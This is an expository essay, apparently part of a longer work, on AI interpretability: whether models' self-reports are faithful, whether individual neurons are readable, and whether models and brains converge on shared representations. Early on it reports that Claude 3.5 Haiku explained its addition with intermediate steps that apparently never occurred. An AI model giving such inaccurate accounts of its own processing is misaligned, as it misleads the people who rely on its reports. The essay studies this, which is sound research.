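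People may be wrong about how they do even the simplest sums. Participants in *Give or Take* said they had remembered the answer to 63 percent of additions, counted for 24 percent and turned 10 percent into an easier problem. But Thevenot and Barrouillet (2020), in *Are small additions solved by direct retrieval from memory or automated counting*, defend the view that adults solve sums like 2 + 3 by counting so fast that they are unaware of it. When people add 1 to a very small number, their response time rises by about 28 milliseconds for each step up in size, compared with only 7 milliseconds for somewhat larger numbers. This looks like counting that works only within a narrow range, but other psychologists attribute the pattern for small sums to interference between memories. *Neural evidence for procedural automatization during cognitive development* raises the same possibility of unnoticed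 counting in children over ten, most of whom say they remember such answers.

The objection is right that a false explanation does not by itself make Haiku unlike a person. But if people's explanations are unreliable too, a human-like explanation is weaker evidence of a human-like process.

Human and model reports may also differ in how wrong they are. Much of Nisbett and Wilson's evidence concerns attitudes and social judgments, and they quote the psychologist George Miller's view that people are conscious of the results of thinking and not of the process. In the school method, the 15 and the carried 1 are results, which a person has to remember while adding the tens. Someone who had just carried a 1 would probably know it, even without knowing how they had recalled that 6 + 9 is 15. Haiku's reply described intermediate results that, as far as anyone has been able to trace, never occurred.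 When a model writes out its working before it answers, however, the later steps can depend on the written ones.

Other reports by models may have a better basis. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes that a genuine report must be accurate and must depend causally on the state it describes, through the model's internal processing rather than text it has already written. Haiku's explanation is not accurate. Accuracy alone is not enough, since a model may correctly call itself a transformer only because its training included that description. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) also requires a causal link, and treats an apparent self-report without one as mimicry of how people talk about themselves.

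The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports mixed evidence on whether models have access to their own states. In one study, a model trained to predict its own behavior did so better than a second model trained on records of that behavior, which suggests that the first had information the records lacked. In another, models' judgments of whether sentences were grammatical matched their own internal probabilities no better than they matched those of other models. Training may improve models' reports about themselves, but apparently more slowly than it improves the skills they are reporting on. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026), models learned to make good decisions long before they could report faithfully on how they made them, and that ability then appeared quite suddenly.

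## Individual neurons and features: are larger models readable?

Some of the neurons that Llama uses for addition looked individually like rules about odd and even numbers, and they formed a circle only when taken together. How easily people can read a large model depends partly on how often neurons have to be interpreted together like this. If most neurons have a meaning of their own, someone could label them one at a time. For years, many researchers thought that most neurons had no such meaning, but in late 2026 several groups reported evidence that they do.

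### A neuron for cats and cars

InceptionV1 is an image-recognition network from 2014 that became a standard subject for people studying single neurons. Many neurons in its early layers were easy to read, such as those that responded to curves at a particular angle. But one neuron deeper in the network responded strongly to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several apparently unrelated things. They found such neurons in language models too, including one in a small model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

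Looking for meaning in single neurons is reasonable because the activation function σ acts on each neuron separately, which removes most of the freedom to rotate a hidden layer. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) says that a layer with such a function has a "privileged basis", but that its features still need not line up with its neurons.

They proposed that networks often store more features than they have neurons, which they call superposition. Each feature gets its own direction in the layer's activity, and the directions overlap slightly. To show that this can happen, they trained small networks to compress a list of n features into m hidden units, with m smaller than n, and then to recover the list:

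h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Here b is a list of constants that training adjusts. Each feature is 0 with probability S and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Training minimizes the sum of I_i(x_i − x′_i)², where I_i is the importance of feature i.

Suppose there are three equally important features and two hidden units, and b is zero. The network can give the features the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which are 120 degrees apart.

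| Features present | Hidden units | Before ReLU | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | (1, 0) | (1, −0.5, −0.5) | (1, 0, 0) |
| Second | (−0.5, 0.87) | (−0.5, 1, −0.5) | (0, 1, 0) |
| First and second | (0.5, 0.87) | (0.5, 0.5, −1) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) |

When only one feature is present, the others receive negative signals. The ReLU turns these into zeros, so the network recovers the list perfectly. When two are present, they interfere, and the network recovers only half of each.

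The network could instead give two features a hidden unit each and always output the average value of the third. If each feature is present 10 percent of the time, the average squared error is about 0.031 with this method and 0.004 with the overlapping directions. If all three are always present, the errors are 0.08 and 0.50, so overlapping is much worse. The trained networks followed the same pattern. With five features and two hidden units, a network stored only the two most important features when all of them were always present, and stored more when features were rare. Networks without a ReLU never stored more features than they had hidden units.

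In the worked example, the first hidden unit responds to all three features, so it is polysemantic. But a polysemantic neuron does not prove superposition, and *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes three other causes of polysemanticity. In one, the features do not overlap but also do not line up with the neurons, like the two units in an earlier example that carried the sum and difference of two inputs.

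### Separating the features

If a layer is in superposition, researchers have to separate its features before they can read them. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that they train on the activity h of the first:

f = ReLU(Eh + c)

reconstruction error = ‖h − Df‖²

E and D are tables of weights, c is a list of constants, and f is a list with many more entries than h. Researchers train these weights and constants much like the substitute for Haiku's MLPs, with a penalty that keeps most entries in f at zero, but they train them to reproduce the activity h instead of what the MLPs compute. Each entry in f stands for one direction in the layer's activity, and researchers label it by looking at the inputs that make it largest.

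*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) reports that sparse autoencoders found extra curve detectors in the network's early layers, which filled gaps in the set known from single neurons. The autoencoders also split some polysemantic neurons into simpler features.

In 2023, individual neurons still looked almost unreadable. Anthropic scored neurons in a small language model on a scale from 0 to 14, and the median neuron got 0, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. In an OpenAI project, about 1.7 percent of neurons counted as interpretable by the project's most generous measure.

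Scale did not seem to make units easier to interpret. Also in 2023, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel tested nine vision models by showing people images that activated a unit strongly and others that activated it weakly, then asking which of two new images would activate it more. People were no better at predicting the responses of units in larger models or models trained on more images. None of the newer models did better than GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1).

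### The argument that networks are already clean

Nick Cammarata, who started the OpenAI project and helped build the case for superposition, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that researchers had misread the evidence and can study most neurons directly, without first separating the features. Cammarata calls the essay informal and its claim a working hypothesis. Goodfire, a company whose business depends on being able to interpret models, published it.

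Nick Cammarata's essay rejects superposition as the explanation for InceptionV1. Gao Yunyi (2026), in *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告*, describes the essay's new account of the cat and car neuron, in which the neuron detects V shapes, including a fox's pointed face, a jet of flame and the spray from a fireboat, and round things push its activity the other way. Researchers had often studied neurons by generating the image that activated them most. InceptionV1's training photographs contain a great many cats and dogs, so these images tended to include whiskers and fur even when the neuron was responding to something else.

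Cammarata also reinterprets the example that introduced superposition in 2020, in which a signal for cars appeared to spread into a group of unrelated dog neurons. If the network were storing the car signal there, later neurons would have to use that combination to recover it, and Cammarata found none that did. According to Gao, the supposed dog neurons detect things that face the camera and look the same on both sides, as many dogs and cars do.

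If the V-shape account is correct, the neuron is readable but not very human-like. Anyone can understand "V shape" and use it to predict the neuron's activity, but people do not usually group foxes with fireboats.

Cammarata then retrained InceptionV1 with ordinary improvements from later networks, keeping its size and training data the same. Almost none of the last-layer neurons in the original were easy to interpret, compared with 99 to 100 percent in the improved version. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly readable. A small network might have one neuron for many kinds of car, while a large one had separate neurons for particular kinds. Under superposition, we would instead expect small networks to combine unrelated things.

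In a more extreme test that Gao describes, Cammarata cut one early layer from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. All 10 were readable, and a single neuron for curves and rings replaced about ten detectors for different angles. This is weaker evidence against superposition than it looks, because most photographs contain curves and the toy networks stored extra features only when features were rare. The results from the last layer are a better test because they involve particular kinds of car, which are rare.

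These findings are consistent with the 2023 study's conclusion that scale alone does not make neurons more readable, because the improvement came from the network's design. They are harder to reconcile with its other finding, that newer designs were no more readable than InceptionV1. The two studies used different tools and standards. Zimmermann and colleagues measured how well people could predict a unit's response, while Cammarata's figure depends on which explanations count as easy to interpret.

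An earlier case also gives reason for caution about such improvements. *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)* describes changing a language model's activation function to make more of its neurons readable. The change worked, but it may also have made other features harder to find.

### An audit of a language model

Cammarata's claims about language models are based on preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters. A neuron in this model can have positive or negative activity, and the two signs can mean different things, so Cammarata counts each sign as a separate "pole". Roughly 90 percent of poles had one main function, about 7 percent had two related ones, and 2 to 4 percent were not yet understood. Cammarata reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters.

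The figures depend on what counts as one job and on how much of the weaker activity the auditor includes. For example, one neuron responds strongly to the *Titanic*, but also weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. The auditing tool looked only at the preceding text, so it listed some of this neuron's activity as unrelated when the neuron was detecting that "boat" was about to come next. Cammarata thinks such errors are common and treats the percentages as a rough guide.

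Cammarata explains most of the remaining mixtures by "recursive generalization", in which a neuron acquires related meanings during training, the way a branch grows smaller branches. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Gao gives the example of a vision neuron for rapeseed flowers, which could extend to other yellow things, round things, dogs in flower fields and eventually broccoli.

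A patient observer can link almost any two things in a few steps. Cats and cars, for example, are both things people keep at home. Cammarata can partly answer this objection because researchers can save copies of a network during training and check whether the neuron acquired its meanings in that order. But the history is better at explaining the mixture of meanings than at predicting it. Someone who knew only that the neuron had started with "iy" would not guess "do it yourself", so the neuron is readable only to someone who knows the whole list.

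Researchers were divided over the essay. *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that one researcher called it a major moment in scientific history, while Chris Potts of Stanford University considered it little more than a hunch. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall picture. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026) adds that Nanda thought the essay stretched the meaning of "readable" too far. Cammarata acknowledged that some readers had taken the claims further than intended, and that it was still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

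### Whether the descriptions predict anything

In November 2026, Goodfire published *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a technical paper that tested the idea more strictly on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This is a mixture-of-experts model, which divides its neurons into groups called experts and uses only some of the experts for each token (a word or part of a word).

The researchers first switched off the weakest 92.2 percent of the activity in the chosen experts. This raised the model's loss, its average prediction error, by 2.9 percent. On the negative log-likelihood scale used for Centaur, a loss of 2 would have risen to about 2.06, so the model would typically have given the correct next token about 6 percent less probability. The researchers also traced what caused each neuron to fire and how later neurons used its output. Most neurons had one role, or one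 that mattered far more than the rest. The researchers accept that some neurons really are polysemantic.

They then had AI agents write a description of each neuron and tested the descriptions. Given a description, a judge model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95 percent accuracy. It could also write text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. They also replaced a neuron's strong activity with values predicted from its description, which undid 73 percent of the recoverable damage from switching the neuron off.

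The 95 percent figure is weaker evidence of readability than it seems. Random text rarely mentions Colorado, so a judge could pick out passages about Colorado without knowing whether the neuron also fires for Utah. The replacement test is better evidence and comes close to testing readability directly, because the description has to predict how strongly the neuron fires at each token, and the model then has to work using those predictions.

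A neuron's effect on the output can also explain why it responds to apparently unrelated inputs. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in a Llama model that responds to text about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and to text about the writer of the Gospel of John. In both cases, the neuron makes "John" more likely as the next token. An automated description based on when the neuron fires did not mention John.

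Shone and Dunlap, both of Anthropic, found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at the same time in about 1 percent or fewer of the sampled cases. This makes Cammarata's claim more credible, since the test came from outside Goodfire. But the claim only covers one moment at a time, so a neuron could still contribute unrelated concepts at different times.

They also found that they usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, although most of those neurons represented something related to the fact. Their follow-up, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), used readable neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than searching for keywords or similar passages but worse than classifiers trained on labeled examples.

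Neurons may be readable even if other parts of the model are in superposition. In a transformer, each layer adds its output to a shared list of numbers called the residual stream, which later layers take as input. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects something like superposition in this stream but not in the neurons, because the stream needs compression much more, and superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. The sizes in Llama 3.1 8B make this plausible, since each of its 32 layers has about 14,000 MLP neurons, and all of them write to a stream of 4,096 numbers.

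### Larger models use more neurons at once

Even if every neuron has a simple description, a larger model may need more of them to produce each token. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured this in 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. For each model, the group counted how many of the most active neurons it had to keep to limit the rise in loss to 2.9 percent, the figure from Goodfire's paper. The table shows the results for four families of models without experts.

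| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The share of a model's neurons needed to account for one token fell with size in all four families, for example from 37.9 to 21.5 percent in Gemma 3. Larger models are cleaner by that measure. But the largest Gemma 3 has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so the number a person would have to consider for one token still rose twentyfold, from 14,000 to 286,000.

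Part of this increase may come from the method. Larger models usually have a lower loss, so a 2.9 percent rise allows them a smaller absolute error. The study also counts neurons without testing whether anyone can describe them, and many of the 286,000 may do similar things.

inneratom-ai found that the 7.8 percent of neurons in Goodfire's experiment was also a favorable figure. Goodfire left one expert, which is active for every token, untouched. Once it is included, the model kept about 18 percent of its active neurons. In two other mixture-of-experts models, neurons looked selective largely because the model had already sorted similar tokens into the same expert. The group has not yet checked whether this applies to the model that Goodfire tested.

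A larger model would be easier to describe if it reused the same features in more situations, and some evidence suggests this happens across languages. Lindsey and colleagues compared the features active when a model read a paragraph with those active when it read a translation. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared more than twice the proportion of its features between languages that a smaller model did. When they asked Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, the same features for smallness and for opposites were active each time. Features specific to one language mattered mostly near the model's input and output.

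People would recognize a concept of smallness that does not depend on the language, and someone who has labeled such a feature in English does not have to relabel it in Chinese. The result is also evidence that representations become less fractured with scale, at least for common concepts. But the comparison covers only two models, and the features came from substitutes that approximate them. A feature that is active in both languages may also have a somewhat different role in each.

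### Why labels may not be enough

Most of the evidence that neurons are readable concerns their strongest activity. Tigges and colleagues found that neurons have most of their influence above the 97th percentile of their activity or below the 3rd, and that descriptions of neurons work best in those ranges. Ignoring the rest does little harm on average, but it could still cause large errors on a few kinds of text. In the small networks that Lampinen and colleagues trained, a feature responsible for only 5 percent of the variance completely determined one of the outputs. Weak activity could be similarly important for a rare skill.

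Counting neurons does not measure their importance either. Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million MLP neurons, or 3.3 million poles, so 2 to 4 percent would be 65,000 to 130,000 unexplained poles. Switching off just 28 neurons in Llama ruined most of its addition. If a model does something in a way that has no human name, the neurons responsible are probably more likely than others to be unexplained.

Other neurons may end up with a wrong label. Experts accepted the label "cats and cars" for years, and it fitted the images they had. "V shapes" fits more images, including those that push the neuron's activity in the opposite direction, but better tools could replace it too. People look for patterns they already have words for, and AI agents trained on human text are likely to do the same. A description is more trustworthy if it predicts new cases that its author did not choose, especially near misses,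 where a slightly wrong description would fail.

The strong feature hypothesis holds that a network's computation consists of features, each with its own direction and function, so that a complete list of them would in principle explain the model. Critics object that even a list with correct labels would not be enough. If a model understands dogs because it has a dog feature, researchers still have to explain why activity in that direction represents dogs. That explanation has to include what produces the activity and what the rest of the network does with it, so researchers need to understand a feature's function to understand the feature.

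Some of a system's behavior may also have no feature of its own. The philosopher Daniel Dennett described a chess program that, according to the designer of a rival program, "thinks it should get its queen out early". The description predicted the program's play, but no part of the program represented that rule. The tendency came from many parts working together. Someone could label every part correctly and still miss the tendency unless they worked out how the parts combine or watched the program play.

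The numbers and months in Llama present a milder version of the problem. Each position on a circle depends on at least two directions, so a list of single directions would miss the circle even though the circle is easy to describe. Cammarata's 90 percent is therefore compatible with a much more pessimistic figure from Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, who wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of the inner workings of the best models, according to *Media Monitor*. Cammarata was estimating the share of poles with one main function, and most of the inner workings may lie in how the neurons interact.

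## The hypothesis that capable systems converge on the same representations

Labels for one model's neurons would be more useful if other models had the same features, and easier to trust if people had them too. One general reason to expect this is that people and AI models learn about the same world. If one way of representing it works best, every system that becomes capable enough should arrive at it. This is the strongest general argument for human-like internals because it doesn't depend on similar behavior. In measurements so far, networks share a small set of dimensions with each other and with the brain, but each also has many of its own.

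### The Platonic representation hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that networks trained on different data for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of things. A photograph of a harbor and a written description of it are like two shadows of the same thing, so a model trained on photographs and a model trained on text could both learn about harbors without ever receiving the same input.

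"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" gives three reasons to expect convergence. The first is that every task rules out some representations, so fewer are good enough for a thousand tasks than for ten. Predicting text amounts to many tasks at once, because continuing a recipe and continuing a court ruling take different knowledge.

Larger models should also converge because they can represent more. Two small networks may both lack the capacity for the best representation and learn different ones instead, while two large networks can both learn the best one.

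However, larger networks can also fit the same data in more ways, which could lead them to different representations. Training tends to favor simple solutions, though, and Huh and colleagues think this tendency grows with network size, so they expect large networks to settle on the same simple solution.

The argument from tasks doesn't apply to a network that only has to draw one skull. Even a strict preference for small weights left the linear networks' hidden layers free to rotate, so these arguments support convergence in how systems arrange items, not in what single units represent. Huh and colleagues also define their claim by the similarities between items.

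They also prove a version of it for an idealized world. Suppose a network learns to distinguish pairs of observations that occur close together from pairs picked at random. It does best if the similarity between its representations of two observations equals, up to a constant, their pointwise mutual information:

PMI(a, b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))]

P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur close together, and P(a) and P(b) are their separate probabilities. If snow appears in 10 percent of scenes, sleds in 2 percent and both in 1 percent, snow and sleds occur together five times as often as by chance. Their PMI is log 5, or about 1.6. If every photograph has exactly one matching description, the words have the same frequencies as the pictures, so both networks learn the same similarities.

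Colors come close to this ideal. Huh and colleagues derived roughly the same arrangement of colors from models of text as from how often colors occur together in images, and both arrangements resembled the way people perceive colors. But much of what people write has no matching photograph. Huh and colleagues give the example of a sentence about believing in freedom of speech, and suggest that two models can agree only as far as their inputs contain the same information.

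### Counting shared neighbors

Their main measure is the overlap between nearest neighbors. For each photograph in a captioned set, they find the k other photographs with the most similar activations in the vision model, and the k other captions with activations most similar to its caption's in the language model. The score is the share of the k items that appear on both lists, averaged over the whole set. For example, if the three nearest neighbors of a lighthouse are a cliff, a harbor and a boat in the vision model, and a harbor, a boat and a lamp in the language model, the lighthouse scores 2/3.

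Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models using photographs alone. Models that did well on more tasks had more neighbors in common, while the weaker ones differed from each other. They also compared vision models with language models using captioned images from Wikipedia, and found that language models that predicted text better agreed more with the vision models.

The agreement between vision and language reached only 0.16, on a scale where 1 is perfect. With k = 10, the two models shared an average of 1.6 of 10 nearest neighbors. Chance would give about 0.1 in a set of 1,024 pairs, so the agreement is real, but most of the neighbors were different. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a major difference.

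### Natural abstractions

In 2021, the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth proposed a related idea called the natural abstraction hypothesis. He claims that most of the world can be summarized by the small amount of information that affects things far away. For example, a box of gas contains an enormous number of molecules, but its effects on things far away depend almost entirely on a few numbers, such as temperature and pressure. Wentworth also claims that a wide range of efficient learners will find the same summaries, and that everyday human concepts such as "tree" are mostly summaries of this kind.

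Wentworth and David Lorell later made the idea more precise. In their account, once we know a natural summary of several things, those things are independent of each other, and we can work out the summary from any one of them alone. Suppose two people each toss the same bent coin ten thousand times. If we know the coin's probability of landing heads, one person's record gives no further information about the other's. We can also work out that probability almost exactly from either record alone.

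Now suppose another learner uses a different summary, M, that also makes the two records independent. M must determine the coin's tendency too. Someone who knows M can still work out the tendency from either record, so if M didn't already determine it, the first record would give information about the second, and the records would not be independent given M.

This result is stronger than an appeal to simplicity because it holds for any learner whose summary meets the required conditions. But it assumes that both learners make the same predictions about the records, and it doesn't show that "tree" or "apology" meets those conditions.

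Wentworth's hypothesis is about which summaries a learner has, while the Platonic hypothesis is about the similarities between all the items it represents. A model could contain every natural summary along with thousands of other features, and items might then have quite different nearest neighbors in that model than in another. A low neighbor score is therefore stronger evidence against the Platonic hypothesis than against Wentworth's. But Wentworth's hypothesis is harder to test, because someone has to work out which summaries are natural before looking for them in a model.

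### Corrections to the measured convergence

More capable models are usually larger, and size alone can raise a similarity score. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two causes. When a layer has thousands of units and researchers compare only about a thousand images, unrelated models will show many correlations by chance. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report only the best match. Two models with 12 layers each allow 144 comparisons, and two with 48 layers each allow 2,304, so the best match will tend to be higher for deeper models even if their representations don't correspond.

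To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the pairing between images and captions, which makes any remaining similarity accidental. They repeat the whole search for the best layers many times and find a threshold τ that accidental scores exceed only 5 percent of the time. If s is the original score, the corrected score is

(s − τ) / (1 − τ)

or zero if s is below the threshold. A score of 0.40 with a threshold of 0.30 becomes 0.14.

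Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models from the original comparison. Before the correction, centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares all the similarities between items at once, rose with the language models' ability, with a correlation of 0.86. Afterwards the correlation was 0.45, and the scores no longer rose systematically with size. The correlation for the neighbor measure stayed near 0.85. Models increasingly agreed on which items were neighbors, but not on how far apart those items were. Gröger and colleagues call this weaker claim the Aristotelian representation hypothesis, after Plato's student.

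Shuffling can't remove similarity that comes from the models' shared design. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports a CKA of 0.864 between language models with random weights and only 0.612 between trained ones. Models with similar designs respond similarly to the same text even before training. Training may still produce convergence, but a high score between two language models is weak evidence of it without an untrained pair for comparison.

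In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) doubt that even the neighbor measure shows much convergence. In a set of 1,024 images, the nearest neighbors of a car may be the few other vehicles. In a much larger set, a vision model can find cars in the same pose, while a language model finds captions about the same make of car. Both choices are reasonable, but they no longer match. When they enlarged the set to 15 million, the score for one vision model and one language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008.

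The score should fall somewhat as the set grows, because an item's ten nearest neighbors are much closer to it in a larger set. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) concludes that the collapse is at least partly an effect of the set's size. But size can't be the whole explanation, because pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the enlarged sets. The score for vision and language also stayed stable when Koepke and colleagues let k, the number of neighbors compared, grow to 1 percent of the set.

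This helps reconcile the two critiques. Ten neighbors out of 1,024 is also about 1 percent, so what Gröger and colleagues call local agreement may be little more than agreement about broad categories. Koepke and colleagues found a similar pattern in ImageNet photographs with long captions. The RSA score between vision and language was 0.75 when they used only the three strongest directions in each model's activity, and 0.55 when they used all the directions.

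One result fits this picture less well. Within a single category, such as one breed of dog, vision and language models agreed 77 to 85 percent as well as two vision models did. For the ordering of all images, the figure was only 51 to 58 percent. So vision and language models probably agree on some finer distinctions as well as on categories.

Koepke and colleagues also found that, among recent language models, better scores on tests of reasoning and knowledge no longer came with the expected increase in agreement with vision models. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, attribute much of this to poor captions. Across 21 language models, scores on a test of general knowledge correlated with agreement at 0.66 when the images had detailed captions written by people. With short synthetic captions, the correlation was 0.26 and not significant.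 Shortening the detailed captions to a tenth of their length lowered the correlation only from 0.66 to 0.59, so the quality of a caption seems to matter more than its length.

This only partly restores the case for the trend. The 21 models include both old and new families, so a correlation across all of them is a weaker test than predicting the new models from the old. Herbst and colleagues also used 1,024 pairs at a time, which again measures fairly coarse agreement. Scores on a mathematics test did not correlate significantly with agreement, so any convergence may involve knowledge of the visible world more than reasoning.

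With good captions, separately trained vision and language models reached a neighbor score of just over 0.3. That was higher than the score for CLIP, which was trained to match images with text, but well below the roughly 0.5 for two models of the same kind.

### Dimensions that networks share with brains

The argument from a shared world should also apply to brains. In *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, Chen and Bonner (2025) examined more than 200,000 dimensions from vision networks that differed in their starting weights, design or training task. Each dimension was a principal component, one of a set of uncorrelated directions ordered by how much the activity varies along them. They measured how universal each dimension was by predicting it from weighted sums of each other network's activity and taking the median accuracy across those networks. They then tried to predict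 the same dimensions from fMRI recordings of eight people looking at the same 872 photographs.

Most dimensions scored close to zero on both tests, but a small group scored high on both. In the three sets of trained networks, the correlation between the two scores ranged from 0.61 to 0.68. Part of this correlation arises because dimensions with more variance tend to be more universal. When Chen and Bonner controlled for each dimension's rank by variance, the correlations fell to between 0.29 and 0.40.

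They then reduced each network to its 10 or even 5 most universal dimensions and compared it with the visual cortex using RSA. The scores hardly fell, and on average rose slightly. In late layers, the universal dimensions grouped photographs into people, animals, food and sports, while the least universal ones had no clear organization.

Untrained networks also shared dimensions with each other, but these mostly reflected coarse patterns of light and dark and matched the brain much less well. So a feature can be universal without being brain-like. Chen and Bonner point out that networks trained to count red pixels would all represent that count but have little else in common with a brain.

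Muzellec and Kar (2025), in *Reverse Predictivity*, focus more on what networks and brains do not share. Neuroscientists usually test how well a network predicts neurons. Muzellec and Kar also used neurons in macaque inferior temporal cortex (IT) to predict network units. Good models explained about 50 percent of the variance in IT, but IT neurons could not predict many of the models' units. Between two monkeys, prediction worked about equally well in both directions.

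The main test used 1,320 images of ten kinds of object, according to York University's *Rethinking brain-like artificial intelligence* (2026). Muzellec and Kar's conference paper *Beyond One-Way Mapping* (2025) describes recordings from 288 sites in two macaques. The inferior temporal (IT) cortex has vastly more neurons than that, so a model unit that these recordings don't predict might still have a counterpart elsewhere in IT. The comparison between monkeys makes limited sampling less likely to explain the whole asymmetry, because it was based on similarly few recordings.

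The conference paper also compared the 10 percent of units that best matched IT with the worst 10 percent. The best-matching units more accurately predicted how well people and monkeys told objects apart. How closely a unit matches the brain is therefore some evidence of whether it supports human-like behavior.

### A small core with many extra dimensions

Ten dimensions can preserve a network's similarity to the brain even though much of the network has no counterpart there. Mineault (2026), in *Platonic Representations in visual cortex*, attributes this to how the usual similarity measures weight variance. Dimensions along which activity varies a lot dominate the score, and the many low-variance ones barely affect it.

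Consider an invented network and brain that share five dimensions. Each also has dimensions that the other lacks.

| | Network | Brain |
|---|---|---|
| Shared dimensions | 5, with a variance of 18 each | 5, with a variance of 18 each |
| Own dimensions | 100, with a variance of 0.1 each | 5, with a variance of 2 each |
| Total variance | 100 | 100 |

If all the dimensions are uncorrelated apart from the shared ones, which are identical in both systems, CKA reduces to

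CKA = Σ aᵢbᵢ / √(Σ aᵢ² × Σ bᵢ²)

where aᵢ and bᵢ are the variances of dimension i in the network and the brain, and are zero where a dimension is missing. The sum on top is 5 × 18 × 18 = 1,620. The two sums underneath are 1,621 and 1,640, because squaring makes the small variances almost vanish. CKA is therefore 0.99, although 100 of the network's 105 dimensions do not exist in the brain.

Predicting one system from the other gives a very different result. If every neuron and every unit carried a single dimension, the network would predict 5 of the brain's 10 neurons, or 50 percent, and the brain would predict 5 of the network's 105 units, or about 5 percent. *Bidirectional representational alignment between biological and artificial neural networks* (2026) combines the two into one score, 2FR / (F + R), where F and R are the variance explained in each direction. The score here would be about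 9 percent, because the formula gives a low result when either value is low. Real units mix several dimensions, so actual results are less extreme.

Chen and Bonner's findings are compatible with Muzellec and Kar's. Chen and Bonner also predicted network dimensions from brain activity, and most of those dimensions scored near zero. The two groups differ mainly in whether they emphasize the few dimensions that match or the many that do not.

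But the extra dimensions are not all small. Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, extended the earlier work on VGG-16's dimensions to 162 models. They calculated how similar each model's representations of 22,248 photographs were to one another, broke these similarities down into 50 nonnegative dimensions per model, and measured how consistently each dimension reappeared in the other models. Removing a model-specific dimension typically worsened the reconstruction of a model's similarities as much as removing a universal one. Because the analysis keeps only 50 dimensions per model, it leaves out most of the small ones, so models must also differ in some of their larger dimensions.

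Lampinen and colleagues showed that small dimensions can also matter to a network's output. Mineault suggests that many of the extra dimensions may be brittle features that happen to work on familiar images. In support of this, Muzellec and Kar found that brain activity predicted units better in networks trained to resist adversarial images, which contain tiny changes designed to cause mistakes.

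The brain's visual representations also have many more than ten dimensions. *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex* (2024) reports that people share many more visual dimensions than the few that vary most. Mineault describes findings from mouse visual cortex in which the variance of the nth dimension falls roughly as 1/n. If human dimensions followed the same rule, the largest 10 of 10,000 would carry only about 30 percent of the variance. A network could match those ten perfectly and still lack most of what two people have in common.

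The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) reports that neuroscientists disagree about whether foundation models (large models trained on broad data) that predict brain responses will help explain how brains work. If the Platonic hypothesis held exactly for the brain, neuroscientists could wait for AI to improve and then study the models instead of brains. Mineault thinks this is unlikely because networks have explained only about half of the variance in the inferior temporal cortex (IT) for the last ten years. In a *Journal of Neuroscience* debate in November 2026, Mineault argued that researchers should expect convergence by default and make divergence "a central object of study".

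Both sides can cite the results above. The universal dimensions suggest that a good model's predictions reflect something general about vision, not just the quirks of one network. But a scientist who explained every unit in such a model would spend much of the time on things with no known counterpart in the brain.

### From other models to people

Models could converge with each other without converging with people, because they share things that people don't, including similar designs, overlapping training data and gradient descent. Huh and colleagues also mention that developers often try to imitate human reasoning and performance, which could make models human-like even if other kinds of intelligence are possible. In that case, the convergence would reflect the developers' choices as well as the world.

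Mahner and colleagues provide the best evidence that the two kinds of convergence go together. Models with more universal dimensions better predicted both activity in macaque IT (r = 0.74) and people's choices in the odd-one-out task (r = 0.76). Other researchers had trained nine models further to match human similarity judgments, and Mahner and colleagues found that this made eight of them more universal.

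Agreement with people was still small. The more universal half of a model's dimensions predicted 42 percent of human choices, compared with 37 percent for the other half. Guessing would score 33 percent, and the ceiling was about 67 percent. The researchers did not fit these dimensions to human data, which probably lowered the score but made the comparison a fairer test of whether a model is human-like to begin with.

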